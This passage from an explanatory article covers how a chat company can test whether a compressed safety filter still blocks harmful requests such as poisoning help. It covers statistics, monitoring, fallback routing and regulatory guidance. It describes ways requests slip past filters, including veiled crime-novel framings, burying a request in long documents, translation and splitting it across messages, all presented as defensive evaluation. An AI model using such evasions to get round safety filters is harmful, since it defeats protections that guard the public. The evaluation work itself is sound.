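Targeted collection makes the test practical, but the collected cases differ from real traffic. Staff can search old logs for the names of poisons, ask specialists to write requests or have a language model generate variants. A search that uses the full filter's scores is especially misleading because it finds only requests that the full filter already catches. The test then leaves out requests that both filters miss.

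The company's collection contains 573 plain requests and 200 veiled ones, for example requests that present the poisoning as part of a crime novel. The compressed filter misses one plain request (0.17%) and eight veiled ones (4%). The miss rate in real traffic depends on how many requests are veiled. Two of the 20 in the random sample were, and with that mix the rate would be

$$0.9\times 0.17\%+0.1\times 4\%\approx 0.56\%,$$

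which is below the limit. But two out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 32%, so the miss rate could be anything from 0.2% to 1.4% even if the 0.17% and 4% were exact. The mix may also change after release, because people whose plain requests fail will try veiled ones. A separate limit for veiled requests would therefore be safer than a weighted average.

### Testing many groups

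If the company tests 20 groups instead of one, it may need to correct for the number of tests, depending on what it wants to conclude.

If the team will release the filter only when all 20 groups pass, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. A filter that is over the limit for one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. But this rule can also reject good filters. If a good filter has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20.

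If the company wants to report which groups passed, it needs a correction for testing many groups. Each pass has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and with 20 groups these chances add up. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 20 and tests each group at 0.25%. A test that allows no misses then needs 597 cases per group instead of 299.

The company needs the same correction when it searches for groups that compression has harmed. With 20 groups and no real harm, the chance that at least one looks significantly worse is 64%. In the poisoning test, the compressed filter missed eight requests that the full filter caught, and caught one that the full filter missed. If compression had done no harm, a split at least that lopsided against the compressed filter would occur about 2% of the time, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.25%. The company therefore hasn't proved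 that compression did the damage. The filter still fails, because the company had to show that the filter's miss rate was below 1% and did not.

Trying several compressed versions and keeping one that passes creates the same problem. If eight versions each miss 1% of poisoning requests, the chance that at least one handles 299 cases without a miss is as high as 34%. In an appendix, Shihab and colleagues describe a correction that divides the permitted error by the number of versions tried, though they did not use it for their own results. With eight versions, the correction raises the requirement from 299 cases to 505.

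### Reading the disagreements

The company next runs both filters on a month of logged requests. The two filters make different decisions on 10,000 of the 3 million requests. Reviewers label these 10,000 without knowing which filter blocked which request. At 30 seconds per request, the labeling takes 83 hours.

| Requests blocked by only one filter | Full filter only | Compressed filter only |
|---|---|---|
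| Harmful | 460 | 370 |
| Harmful, about poisoning | 2 | 0 |

The filters treat all other requests alike, so these labels are enough to calculate the difference between them. The compressed filter missed 90 more harmful requests than the full one in the month, or 0.3 points. Labelling every request would have meant reading 300 times as many.

Reviewers also notice groups of requests that aren't on the company's list. Of the 460 harmful requests that only the full filter blocked, 40 are about tracking a former partner's phone but are worded as a parent's worry about a child. None of the 370 that only the compressed filter blocked are like this. The company adds this group to its list and collects new cases for it, because reusing the 40 requests that revealed the problem would bias the test.

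If there are too many disagreements to read, reviewers can start with the largest changes in score. Boggust and colleagues built a tool that sorts items this way. When they tried it on a heavily pruned classifier for blond hair, many of the most affected photographs showed people with silver hair or headwear covering their hair.

The list of disagreements leaves out harmful requests that both filters miss. By the company's figures, there are about 1,130 of these a month, so a reviewer reading a random sample of the requests that both filters let through would find one in every 2,600 on average.

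### Changed wording and longer prompts

Real users phrase requests differently from a test set, so the company rewrites each of its 773 poisoning requests in three ways and runs both filters again on the rewritten versions.

| Form of the request | Missed by the full filter | Missed by the compressed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 9 |
| Inside a long document | 5 | 31 |
| Translated into Spanish | 6 | 14 |
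| Spread over several messages | 19 | 27 |

Compression does the most harm when the request is inside a long document. The rewritten requests do not count as 2,319 independent cases, because versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The table also leaves out ways of writing a request that the company did not think of.

A request that gets past the filter does harm only if the chat model then helps, so the company sends the missed requests to the chat model and reads its replies. If the filter misses 4% of veiled requests, the chat model answers 10% of veiled requests, and the two failures are independent, 0.4% of veiled requests should end in a harmful answer. If the requests that fool the filter also tend to fool the chat model, the share could be as high as 4%. For the same reason, if the company has compressed both models, it has to test them together.

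### The version that users get

Some faults appear only on the device that will run the model. Boggust and colleagues recount a case from interviews with developers in which an object detector produced jittery output after quantization. The developers discovered the jitter only when they ran the detector on the device for a demonstration.

The company therefore installs the exact compressed file on a production server, with the software and input length limit used in deployment, and reruns its stored test requests. If the server cuts requests off after 2,000 tokens and the test machine did not, a poisoning request at the end of a long document never reaches the filter. Matching decisions show that the earlier results apply to the deployed system, but the rerun cannot reveal a weakness that the earlier tests missed.

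The filter needs to be tested again after any later change. Shihab and colleagues require a new calibration whenever the model file, the prompt, the temperature or the choice of pruned weights changes.

### After release

Monitoring needs labels, and human labels are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from another model. Suppose a judge model labels 10,000 requests, and its labels imply that the filter got 4% of the requests wrong. On another 200 requests, the judge's labels imply an error rate of 3.5%, but human labels show 5%. The judge's estimate is therefore about 1.5 points too low, and adding this to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%.

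Their method raises an alarm when the average error rate since release is clearly higher than the original rate plus a set tolerance. It accounts for repeated checks, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

This monitor tracks an average, so failures in a rare group may not trigger it. If the filter missed half the poisoning requests, the overall rate would still stay within a one-point tolerance. Averaging over time also delays the alarm. If the filter works normally for 50 weeks and its error rate then rises by five points, the average since release takes more than 12 weeks to rise by one point, even with unlimited labels. The company could restart the average regularly and run a separate monitor for each important group, but both create more chances for a false alarm.

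Sending doubtful requests to the full filter gives more direct protection. Seven of the nine poisoning requests that the compressed filter missed had scores between 0.25 and 0.44, just below the threshold, and the full filter blocks all seven. If every request in that range goes to the full filter, two misses remain out of 773, which is within the limit. But the company chose the range after looking at these misses, so it has to repeat the test on 773 new poisoning requests. It also has to recheck false alarms, because the full filter will block some harmless requests in that range.

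About 4% of traffic falls in this range. If the compressed filter costs 30% as much to run as the full one, using both this way costs 34% as much, so most of the saving remains. Requests that the compressed filter confidently scores as harmless never reach the full filter. Also sending the full filter a random 1% of traffic would hardly help with poisoning. If three poisoning requests got through each month, the random check would find one roughly every three years.

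### What the EU code and the FDA guidance ask for

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a rule for models that closely resemble one already assessed. According to the European Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter does not mention quantization, pruning or distillation.

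A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause a large-scale harm.
- The model's scores on light-weight benchmarks are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them "within a negligible margin of error".
- There are no known differences, for example in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

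The provider also has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk.

A compressed version of an assessed model could plausibly qualify. The benchmark condition would be easy to meet because lower scores count as a sign of lower risk. That makes sense for a capability such as designing weapons, but a chat model can keep its capabilities and stop refusing harmful requests. The third condition covers this change only if somebody has found it. The chapter gives no number for "negligible", the same weakness Singh's audit found in many published claims about compression.

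The company's filter is not a general-purpose model, but the chapter lists input and output filtering among its examples of safety measures. Samwald and colleagues require providers to test how well such measures work, including against people who try to get around them, to the extent that the case for the model's safety depends on those measures. A provider that relied on a compressed filter would therefore have to test how well it works.

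The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain. The manufacturer describes each change, its risks, the tests it will run and the results that will count as a pass. It can then make the change without a new application, provided it follows the plan. If the modified device fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the change does not go ahead. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same main elements. Its recommendations are not binding.

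The 2024 edition covers some changes to a model's architecture and to the hardware it runs on. To include compression, a manufacturer would have to name it as a specific planned change. The test data should represent the patients the device is for, including by race, sex, age and severity of disease.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The chat company could do the same for its filter. If it compared each update only with the one before, four updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass a two-point margin, even though the filter would have lost six points in total.

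### When testing costs more than compression saves

A developer may object that this testing costs more than a smaller model saves, and for the chat company that is partly right. Suppose the full filter costs $1,500 a month to run. The compressed filter with its fallback saves 66% of that, or $990. Collecting two sets of 773 poisoning requests at ten minutes each takes 258 hours, reading the disagreements takes 83, and the remaining tests take about 60. At $50 an hour, the total is roughly $20,000, which the company would need about 20 months to recover.

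The testing cost hardly depends on traffic, but the saving grows with it. A service with ten times as many requests would recover the testing cost in two months, but it would also expose ten times as many people to any fault.

A company can therefore match the amount of testing to what is at stake.

| Tier | When it applies | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every compressed version | Compare both models' scores on stored traffic, set a new threshold, run the exact file on the target machine |
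| 2 | Every version that goes to users | Check the limit for each named group on existing labelled cases, read the few hundred largest disagreements |
| 3 | The filter is the main protection against a severe harm, or a lower tier finds a problem | Collect rare cases, test changed wording, read all disagreements, monitor important groups separately |

In the EU chapter, Samwald and colleagues similarly ask for lighter tests throughout a model's life and deeper ones when the results justify them. They let providers reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

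The company can also reuse its 773 poisoning requests to test each later compressed filter in minutes. The requests stop being a fair test once developers start adjusting the filter to pass them, so the company should keep some cases that the developers never see.

A small developer may never afford the third tier, but it can still keep the full model for the most dangerous categories or limit its claims. First-tier results could justify saying that scores on ordinary traffic barely changed, but not that the compressed filter still stops people who ask for help with poisoning somebody.
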